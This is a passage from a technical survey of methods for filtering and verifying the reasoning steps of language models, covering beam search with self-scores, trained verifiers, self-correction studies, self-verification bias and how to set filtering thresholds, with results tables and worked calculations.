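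Suppose the system can keep only one of two first steps. The first has unusual wording but a good self-score (P = 0.30, C = 0.90), so E is 0.52. The second has predictable wording but a low self-score (P = 0.60, C = 0.20), so E is 0.35. With τ at 0.1, the system is between five and six times as likely to keep the first as the second.

A step survives here if it scores well against the other candidates, with no threshold to pass, so when every candidate is wrong, a wrong one gets through. A correct step can also be discarded because another scored higher, although that does no harm if the other is correct too.

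The results for Codex on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show how much each part contributed:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, no search | 72.0% | 300 |
| Search with self-scores only | 74.5% | |
| Search with word probabilities only | 77.1% | |
| Search with both | 80.2% | 27,700 |
| Majority vote, no search | 80.4% | 7,400 |
| Search with both, then a vote | 85.5% | 550,000 |

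The full method gained 8.2 points over a single chain. Searching with word probabilities, which needs no self-evaluation, contributed 5.1 of those points, and adding the self-scores contributed the other 3.1. A plain majority vote matched the accuracy of the single chain from the full search and used about a quarter of the tokens.

Xie and colleagues also compared search and voting with similar amounts of computation, using Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters. Search scored higher on GSM8K (46.1% to 41.8%) and on four other sets of mathematics problems, but slightly lower on two sets of commonsense questions (70.6% to 71.0%, and 74.0% to 74.4%). Search helped more with longer chains. For Codex on GSM8K, the gain over a single chain was 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on those with nine or more, which is consistent with search stopping some errors from spreading.

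On commonsense questions, the scores hardly differed between right and wrong chains, which is consistent with the weak results there. One question was whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The chain's answer was no, because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. Its steps scored well because they sounded logical, but the question was about what the goddesses stand for, and the expected answer was yes. In mathematics, a program that gave the right answer got low scores, apparently because its variable names were badly chosen.

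*Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept the search but took the scores from a separate verifier. The verifier is a small model, DeBERTa, trained to recognise steps that don't follow from what came before. Its training examples included correct mathematics steps with a number changed, steps taken from later in the solution, and steps from unrelated problems. A second round added bad steps written by Llama-2. The search multiplies the verifier's scores along each chain and keeps the five best chains. Multiplying favours short arguments less here than in Entailer, because competing chains have the same number of steps until some finish.

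They tested both kinds of search on GSM8K. The token counts are for the whole test.

| Method | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.0% | 68.8% |
| Search with self-scores | 21.8% (50 million tokens) | 71.3% (12 million) |
| Search with the separate verifier | 31.2% (4 million tokens) | 75.9% (5 million) |

The smaller model, Llama, gained nothing from searching with its own scores, while ChatGPT gained 2.5 points. The comparison favours the verifier somewhat, because the verifier was specially trained in mathematics and Zhu and colleagues ran the competing method at its default settings. Still, Llama produced much better chains when the verifier chose between its steps, which suggests that it generated enough good steps but couldn't identify them from its own scores.

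### Falling back on a direct answer

A system can also discard a bad chain instead of repairing it. Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2024) did this in *Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering*, using small models of 60 to 770 million parameters. In SelF-Reasoner, their system, one model writes a chain and a filter accepts or rejects it. If the filter accepts the chain, a second model extracts the answer from it. Otherwise, the second model answers from the question alone.

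The filter is a separately trained classifier, so the results are not evidence about self-scoring. It also scores whole chains, and it was trained on labels for whether each chain led to the right answer, not whether the claims in it were true.

| Test (model size) | Always answer directly | Always use the chain | SelF-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (60 million) | 71.5% | 66.4% | 69.6% |
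| ScienceQA (220 million) | 83.1% | 79.3% | 83.5% |
| ScienceQA (770 million) | 86.5% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| ECQA (220 million) | 58.1% | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Last letters (220 million) | 64.2% | 76.8% | 80.1% |

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and ECQA, a test of common sense, using the chains lowered accuracy overall, and the filter mostly reversed the loss. The filter raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.1 points over always using the chain, but by less than one point over never using it, and the smallest model would have been more accurate without any chains.

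The system clearly beat both alternatives only on the last task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The filter for this task was a simple rule that rejected any chain missing one of the given words, because the model often replaced a word such as "speakers" with "speaking". Where a rule like this exists, a system doesn't need a model to judge the chains.

In the published error counts for the largest model, which cover 4,241 test questions, the filter rejected about 720 chains that would have led to the right answer. The system fell back on a direct answer, which was wrong in only 124 of those cases, so roughly five out of six false rejections did no harm. The filter also rejected about 500 bad chains, and the direct answer was right for about 220 of them, so the net gain was just under 100 questions. Another 140 bad chains got past the filter and produced wrong answers.

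A strict filter therefore does little harm if the system can fall back on good direct answers. On the last-letters task, direct answers were 12.6 points worse than answers from the chain, so rejecting good chains would do more harm there. The same would apply to any problem that a model can solve only by working through it.

### Deleting claims and rebuilding the chain

The systems so far mostly choose between whole proofs, branches or chains. Deleting individual claims leaves gaps, so a system that does this also has to turn the remaining claims back into an argument. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, which both deletes claims and rebuilds the argument, relying mainly on agreement between several attempts at the same problem.

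CRAFT samples five chains and collects the terms that many of their steps share. It scores each step by how much its words overlap with these terms, and deletes any step that scores more than one standard deviation below the average. Because the cut-off is relative, CRAFT can delete steps even when all of them are correct. If the scores followed a normal distribution, it would delete about 16% of the steps.

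Next, a language model turns each chain into a graph, with steps as nodes and logical relations as links, and assigns a confidence score to each link. A link's weight is 70% this score and 30% the word overlap between the two steps. CRAFT adds up each link's weights over the chains that contain it, divides the sum by five, and deletes the link if the result is below 0.3. It also deletes any steps left without links.

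Say a link has a stated confidence of 0.90 and a word overlap of 0.25, which gives it a weight of 0.705. If two of the five chains contain it, its average is 0.28 and CRAFT deletes it. If three chains contain it, its average is 0.42 and CRAFT keeps it. A link that appears in only one chain averages at most 0.2, so a step that only one chain contains always disappears, however high the stated confidence. Agreement therefore matters more than self-scoring here, and like other agreement scores, CRAFT can keep a mistake that several chains repeat.

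Finally, the model writes a new chain from the surviving graph. It works through the steps in logical order, and its input for each one contains the problem and the earlier steps that lead to it. The model can't copy the deleted steps because they are not in this input, although it could make the same mistake again.

Ling and colleagues report that CRAFT improved accuracy on logical and mathematical benchmarks and beat most of the methods they compared it with. Part of the improvement may come from drawing on five attempts, as majority voting does, rather than from the deletions. A fair test of the deletions would be to rebuild the chain from the same five attempts with nothing removed.

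They chose agreement after a pilot test with four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models looked for faulty steps in given solutions, with and without the correct final answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the effect in the twelfth was tiny. So a system probably can't improve its filter much by choosing an answer first and then checking the steps against it.

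### Repair instead of deletion

Several other systems from 2026 split reasoning into claims or steps but don't delete the doubtful ones. *ChainUQ* (2026) separates a chain's intermediate claims from its conclusion and bases the answer's confidence score on how consistent the reasoning is. Doubtful reasoning lowers the score but doesn't change the answer. This suits someone who wants to know when to distrust a model, and it avoids the gaps that deleting claims can leave in the reasoning.

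More often, the system has the model correct a failed step. In *SAFE* (2026), which deals with questions about supplied documents, an external verifier checks each step as the model writes it. When a step fails, the verifier returns the type of error, an explanation and advice on fixing it, and the model revises the step before going on. This gives the model more information than rejecting the step and sampling another. *VeryTrace* (2026) applies a similar loop to finished chains. The verifier reports which step failed and why, and the model rewrites only that part. This repeats until the chain passes or the system reaches its attempt limit.

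*VeryTrace* also includes a check that any system that deletes claims could use. A language model treats all the established claims as true and checks only whether the conclusion follows from them. This catches answers that don't match the reasoning before them. After a deletion, the same check would show whether the remaining claims still support the answer.

Reasoning models already do some of this repair without a separate system. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined places where such models checked a step and explicitly corrected it. The share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% after correction. The corrected versions contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. The original mistakes stayed in the text, so a model can sometimes avoid using a false claim even when it isn't deleted. But these figures exclude the mistakes that models leave uncorrected,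 where a filter is most useful.

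## Can models tell their own good claims from bad ones?

Filtering relies on a model's ability to recognise its own mistakes once it has written them down. People usually expect this ability because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Completing a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers.

There are also reasons to doubt that models can judge their own claims. Many claims are as hard to check as to produce. For example, a model that hasn't learned when a treaty was signed would struggle both to supply the date and to check it. A model is also likely to rate its false claims highly, because it already rated them as probable enough to write. And most language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, which is closer to writing answers than to judging them.

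### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models are better at judging answers than at writing them. Each of 14 models wrote several answers to each question, then saw them together and chose the best. The researchers compared this choice with an answer picked at random from the same set, which is on average as accurate as asking the model once. The models judged whole answers, not single claims. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (open-ended instructions).

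In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random one. One of the 56, GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, was not run because GPT-4 graded that benchmark. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some of the models.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | −16.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | −5.9 | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +3.2 | +0.5 |
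| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

The only significant gains were by Llama-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both on trivia. Some weaker models chose worse answers than random selection would have. This may be partly because the scoring counted a choice in the wrong format as a choice of the worst answer, although such formatting errors were usually rare.

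These results don't prove that models choose no better than chance, because a test can miss a real difference. Llama-2 70B gained 2.2 points on 1,319 mathematics problems. Chance alone would produce a gain that large about 12% of the time (p = 0.12), which is too often to count as significant, but a real gain of two points could easily give the same result. The strongest models, Llama-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, chose better than chance in 14 of their 15 tests. That would happen about once in 2,000 times if choosing made no difference and the tests were independent, but the tests share questions.

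The gain also depends on how often a model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model's answers to 90% of the questions are either all right or all wrong, and half of its answers to each of the other 10% are right. A perfect judge would then gain only 5 points over a random choice, and a judge that picked a right answer 60% of the time on those mixed questions would gain 1. Jiang and colleagues sampled only fairly probable answers, which were therefore similar. A gain of one point could mean that the model judges poorly, or that it judges fairly well but few questions had both right and wrong answers to choose between.

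Another experiment made it easier to choose between right and wrong answers. For trivia, the wrong answers were replaced with correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics, the wrong numbers were multiplied or divided by 100. The models then chose much better on trivia and somewhat better on mathematics. So the models can reject obviously wrong answers, but their own mistakes are rarely that obvious. This fits the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models judge their own answers less accurately than answers from elsewhere.

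Two older models did better without this help. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on trivia and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. Their first training task was to fill in missing or corrupted text instead of only predicting what comes next, which may have prepared them better for judging. But their training data also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

### Finding mistakes and fixing them

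Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without outside information about whether the first answer was right. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model answered correctly.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with the answer key |
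|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions per benchmark, so its smaller drops in accuracy amount to only a few questions.

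The last column suggests that better judgement would be valuable, but it overstates the benefit on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model told that its first answer is wrong could find the right one half the time with two random guesses among the other four. For GPT-3.5, such guessing would add about 12 points, most of the 13.9 it gained.

Asking a model to review its answer can also imply that something is wrong with it. Llama-2 got 62.0% of the GSM8K problems right at first, and between 43.5% and 58.0% after one review, depending on the wording of the request. Similarly, a filtering prompt that implies an error will cause the model to reject more correct claims.

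Revising an answer involves both finding mistakes and fixing them, so Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each chain. In one chain, PaLM 2 had to sort four words and left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

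The models did much worse. GPT-4 did best overall. In 52.9% of the chains, it either named the exact step with the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own steps, reached 24.7% at best. The PaLM 2 result is direct evidence about self-scored steps, though the model is now very old.

Asking for more checks didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on tracking objects that people swap, but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. Across the models, more elaborate checks led to more false alarms on reasoning chains without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check is another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

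The repair test gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to get a different one, and completed the chain of reasoning from there. For comparison, the test repeated this process from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
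| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing where the error was roughly doubled the corrections in most tasks and more than tripled them for brackets. The process also made up to 11.4% of the originally correct answers wrong. The researchers simulated less accurate error locations and estimated that, for most tasks, the corrections would outweigh the damage once the location was right 60 to 70% of the time. None of the models they tested located errors that accurately overall.

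### Does self-checking improve as models grow?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models gain from filtering their own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored them, and the researchers discarded the low-scoring ones. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128.

A strong model has less room to improve, so the researchers also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 64%, the relative gap is 4/40, or 10%. A rise from 90% to 92% is smaller in points but gives a relative gap of 20%. They averaged the relative gap over all questions.

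On two mathematics benchmarks, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute, at least when the model reasoned about an answer before scoring it. The gain in points showed no such trend. In the Qwen-2 family, for example, filtering with scores from 1 to 10 added 2.78 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.08 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

Other tasks gave very different results. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller models gained nothing. So a particular model can be unable to check answers that are easy to check in theory. On factual questions, no Qwen-2 model gained even one percentage point, which fits the argument that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

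In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the model's stated confidence correlated much more strongly with its later judgement of its own answer on trivia (0.604) than on questions about whether one sentence follows from another (0.090). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because it may only show that the model can recognise which questions are hard for it, and that doesn't help it choose which answer to keep.

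Song and colleagues also had models check one another. Filtering worked better when the checking model was larger and worse when the answering model was larger, because better models make mistakes that are harder to detect. When a model checks its own answers, making it larger therefore improves its judgment but also makes its mistakes harder to find.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks covered grade-school and competition mathematics, sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge of the sciences and social sciences. One model, the solver, answered each problem. The verifier, which was either another model or the same one, reasoned about the answer and then marked the whole solution correct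 or incorrect.

The researchers wanted to know how much a verifier would help if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. They defined verifier gain as

gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the solver is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share t of the right solutions and a share f of the wrong ones, then

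precision = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. The precision, or share of accepted solutions that are right, is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.20), or about 74%, a gain of 14 points. The gain falls to 4 points if the verifier accepts 80% of wrong solutions, and to zero if it accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

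Accuracy alone can hide a verifier's inability to tell good claims from bad ones. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time, even though it catches no errors.

Verifier gain can overstate the improvement from filtering because it pools all the problems. For example, a solver might always get one problem right and another wrong, while its verifier accepts every answer to the first and a tenth of the answers to the second. The precision is about 91% and the solver's accuracy is 50%, so the gain is 41 points. But if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, it will still get the second problem wrong, so its accuracy stays at 50% and the real gain is zero.

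Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by resampling, with up to ten attempts per problem, for all 144 pairings of twelve models. Pairs with higher verifier gains tended to improve more, and the gains matched the improvements more closely with ten attempts than with three. The measure therefore seems suitable for comparing pairs of models, even if it sometimes exaggerates the benefit.

Self-verification gave the smallest gains. Checking by another model of the same family, such as a larger Qwen3 model checking a smaller one, gave somewhat larger gains, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems made more accurate judgements overall, but they also accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions and were no better at improving their own answers.

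Gains were larger on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on common sense, science or general knowledge questions. Gains were also small on matrix multiplication, probably because the only obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

### Bias towards a model's own reasoning

One explanation for these results is that models accept solutions that look like their own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. When the two models came from different families, greater similarity also went with smaller gains.

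A strong model that checks the work of models from other families will often be checking weaker models, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. Some of the difference between self-checking and cross-checking could come from this rather than from a bias towards familiar reasoning.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations. It tested six verifiers on questions about medical images and analyzed only the wrong answers, adjusting for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how easily each model's errors are accepted. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

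This evidence for the bias is strong, although it comes from whole answers about images. The bias may affect reasoning claims less when a model can check them by calculation.

Training for reasoning seems to make models worse at catching their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training. The trained models solved more problems and were better at checking other model families' work, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. Perhaps the training removes only the mistakes a model can recognise, so the model misses more of those that remain.

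Training can improve a language model's ability to judge its own solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising that task.

### Do the checks that models write do any work?

Lu and colleagues found little benefit from self-verification in the strongest models, while Song and colleagues, who studied only models without reasoning training, found that it improved with scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These older families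 also gained more from self-verification, as expected if the explanation is right.

Some of the conflict may come from the studies' different measures. Song and colleagues found a trend in the relative gap but not in the gain in points, and verifier gain is measured in points. Both studies could be right if stronger models capture a larger share of a smaller number of possible improvements.

The explanation based on spontaneous checking also works only if those checks have an effect, which searching for the word "wait" can't show. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps that reasoning models wrote on mathematics problems. About 85 to 95% of the models' rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

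The checks may still be useful. If most steps are right, most checks should confirm them, and a check that finds a mistake one time in ten may be worth having. Removing the checks is a better test of whether they help. Whenever a model started to recheck something, Long and colleagues inserted a sentence to tell it that the result needed no further checking.

| Model | Normal accuracy | All rechecks discouraged | Only rechecks unlikely to help discouraged |
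|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Discouraging every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points and shortened the reasoning by 11 to 13%. In the last column, the system looked up 30 similar rechecks from earlier problems and discouraged the new one only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. Accuracy then stayed about the same or rose slightly in two models and fell by less than a point in the third.

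Some of the checks therefore work. Their value is also close to the 2.1 to 2.5 points that the largest Qwen-2 model gained from different kinds of self-filtering in Song and colleagues' tests. This fits the idea that newer models already get the same benefit during their first attempt, though the comparison is rough because the models and problems differ. The inserted sentence may also have done harm by labeling a wrong result as right, and some models went back to checking anyway.

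*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the later text in a reasoning trace has no effect. The researchers estimated the probability of the correct answer from the internal states of nine open models after each step, and used it to estimate when the models had settled on an answer. The models often settled well before the answer appeared in the text. In 58% of the mismatches detected between the internal state and the text, the internal probability barely moved while the model went on writing.

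In 314 chains with such steps that the researchers examined closely, the answer never changed during any of them. This is partly because the researchers had selected these steps for their lack of change. Their other tests are more convincing. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, and cutting a chain off at one of them gave answers 7.8 points more accurate than cutting it off at a random step.

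These steps include all kinds of writing, not only checks. Still, a model that writes "let me verify" after it has settled on an answer may not be testing it. A filter that treats such phrases as evidence that a claim is sound would only be counting words. The 96% figure probably overestimates considerably how often Qwen3 does any real checking.

### Can newer models find the wrong step?

Most of the evidence concerns whole answers or older models. Tests of newer models on individual steps are more encouraging, but they mostly use steps that other models wrote, so they may overstate how well a model would judge its own steps.

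For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps and marked a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. The score, balanced F1, combines the share of right steps a verifier accepts with the share of wrong steps it rejects. It is low if either share is low, so a verifier that accepts every step scores zero.

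| Verifier | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |

The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's results imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only 14% of wrong ones.

GPT-5 did far worse in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026). GPT-4 and GPT-5 found the first error in only 4.7 to 10.0% of flawed solutions, even though one of the two problem sets was GSM8K, which is much easier than olympiad mathematics. Ability is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The prompt, the numbering of the steps or the amount of reasoning allowed may have contributed, so a model's error-finding score is hard to interpret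 without the details of the test.

In *Reasoning Jury* (August 2026), Wang, Singh and colleagues tested newer models on the Hard2Verify solutions, using a prompt that asked for detailed descriptions of each fault. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. When Opus 4.6 marked a step as wrong, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps, so as a filter it would discard few good steps but keep many errors.

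They also combined the judgements of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model. The copies either debated the faults they had found or passed them to a judge to merge. The group beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini by up to 12 points, although a single copy did worse than all three. Since the copies were identical, at least some of the errors a single copy missed must have been missed by chance, not because the model was unable to detect them. Running a self-scoring filter several times might therefore catch some of the errors that a single run misses.

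Models still have more trouble finding where an argument first goes wrong than recognising a sound one. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.97 to 0.99 at the first level of difficulty, but 0.71 to 0.75 when they also had to explain where and how a faulty proof failed.

The same is true of agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash judged 81.6% of agents' steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One likely reason is that an early mistake causes later ones, which are easier to see.

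In *CatchBench* (2026), models read records of failed agent runs and had to name the step that decided the failure. GPT-5.5 got 45.2% right, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the decisive step in about half of the runs. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Filtering reasoning claims is also somewhat easier than this task, because the decisive mistake in an agent's run can be a poor decision rather than a false statement.

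## Where should the threshold be set?

A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong claims but rejects more correct ones, so the best setting depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the answer.

### The share of wrong claims that remains

Suppose a share e of the claims is false before filtering. The filter keeps a share t of the true claims and a share f of the false ones. The false claims that it keeps then make up ef of the original total, and the true ones make up (1 − e)t. Therefore

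share of wrong claims among those kept = ef / (ef + (1 − e)t)

This is one minus the precision that Lu and colleagues used to define verifier gain. Filtering helps if the result is lower than e. Dividing both sides by e and rearranging gives f < ef + (1 − e)t, which simplifies to f < t. So filtering lowers the share of wrong claims only if it keeps true claims more often than false ones. If it keeps both at the same rate, the share doesn't change, however many claims it discards.

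For example, take 100 claims, 20 of them false, and two possible thresholds (the counts are invented):

| Threshold | True claims kept | False claims kept | Wrong share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| Loose | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 10% |
| Strict | 56 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 5.1% |

The loose threshold removes 12 false claims and loses 8 true ones. The strict threshold removes only 5 more false claims and loses another 16 true ones. This pattern is typical of useful scores, because the lowest-scoring claims are mostly false and raising the threshold further removes claims that are mostly true.

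*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of odds. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a claim is true by t/f. The odds here start at 4 to 1. The loose threshold multiplies them by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, raising them to 9 to 1. The strict threshold multiplies them by about 4.7, raising them to nearly 19 to 1.

The result also depends on what share of the claims were false before filtering. If half were false, the same two thresholds would leave 31% and 18% of the remaining claims wrong. A threshold that works well on easy problems can therefore let through far more errors on hard ones, even if the model judges claims equally well on both.

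### What a long chain loses

Losing even 10% of true claims matters when an answer needs many of them. If a chain needs ten true claims and the filter's rejections are independent, the loose threshold, which keeps 90% of true claims, keeps all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The strict threshold, which keeps 70%, does so with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. To keep all ten 90% of the time, the filter would have to keep about 99% of true claims.

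If the chain also contains two false claims, the loose threshold has a 36% chance of removing both, and the strict one has a 72% chance. But the chance of removing both and keeping all ten true claims is 13% under the loose threshold and only 2% under the strict one. On average, though, a smaller share of the claims that remain are wrong under the strict threshold.

Rejections probably aren't independent, since a model with low confidence on a topic will tend to give all the claims about it low scores. This makes it more likely that every true claim in a chain survives. For instance, if the filter kept every true claim in half of the chains, and kept each one independently with 80% probability in the other half, it would keep 90% overall, but all ten would survive in 55% of chains.

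A lost claim also matters less if the answering model can work it out again. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem and had them finish it. To compare the effects of missing and wrong steps, they deleted some of the steps in one version and changed the result of a calculation in another, using 100 problems for each kind of change.

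| Model | Accuracy change, steps missing | Accuracy change, one wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −15 points | −58 points |
| Ministral 8B | −10 | −29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3 | −35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | −25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | −2.2 | −18 |

In one problem, the solution wrongly added 42 and 14 to get 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved that and answered 27 instead of 28. When steps were missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked them out and finished the solution, while Ministral 3B guessed.

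These results favour a strict threshold, at least for models that can fill gaps, but the problems were easy and contained all the numbers needed to redo the missing steps. A model can restore a claim that follows in a step or two from the question and the remaining claims, but it can't derive a date it doesn't know, and it may not come up with the same good idea again. The gaps also have to be fairly small. *Mind the Gap: Bridging Thought Leap for Improved Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2025), a study of how to fill in missing steps, avoids deleting four steps out of six because so little context would remain that the model would in effect have to write a new solution.

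If the model could restore each lost claim nine times out of ten, the chance of having all ten claims would rise to 90% under the loose threshold and 74% under the strict one. However, the model could also restore false claims.

Some systems replace a rejected step instead of leaving a gap. This favours a stricter threshold, as long as the system can make enough attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates the chance of success as the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, multiplied by the precision. Suppose 80% of attempts are correct and the keep rates are the same as before:

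| Attempts allowed | Success, loose threshold | Success, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 56% |
| 2 | 86% | 79% |
| 3 | 89% | 88% |
| 4 | 90% | 92% |
| No limit | 90% | 95% |

The strict threshold overtakes the loose one at the fourth attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent, so a model that keeps making the same mistake will gain less from trying again.

### A cut-off based on costs

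If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Say a retained error costs a and a false rejection costs b. A claim with probability p of being true has an expected cost of (1 − p)a if the filter keeps it and pb if the filter discards it. Keeping it is cheaper when (1 − p)a < pb, which gives

p > a / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping a wrong claim is four times as bad as discarding a correct one, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A claim scored 0.75 would then have an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1 if kept and 0.75 if discarded, so the filter should discard it. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan, and *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that it is the best rule when only a calibrated score is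 available.

Of the 100 claims, 21 pass the loose threshold but not the strict one, and 16 of those 21 (76%) are true. If keeping a false claim is four times as bad as discarding a true one, the filter should discard this group, because fewer than 80% of its claims are true. The loose threshold keeps 8 false claims and discards 8 true ones, for a total penalty of 8 × 4 + 8 = 40. The strict threshold keeps 3 false claims and discards 24 true ones, for a lower total of 3 × 4 + 24 = 36. If keeping a false claim were only three times as bad, the loose threshold would be slightly better, with a penalty of 32 compared with 33.

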